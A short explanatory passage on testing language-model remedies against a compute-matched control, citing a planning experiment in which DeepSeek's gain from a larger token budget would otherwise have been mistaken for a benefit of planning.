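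To find out whether a remedy is worth using, the tester should run the same items with and without it, using about the same amount of compute. For example, the tester should compare five attempts with one attempt that has five times the output budget. In Vasileva's planning experiment, the control had the same number of tokens as the version with a plan. Without that control, DeepSeek's improvement from the larger budget would have looked like a benefit of planning.
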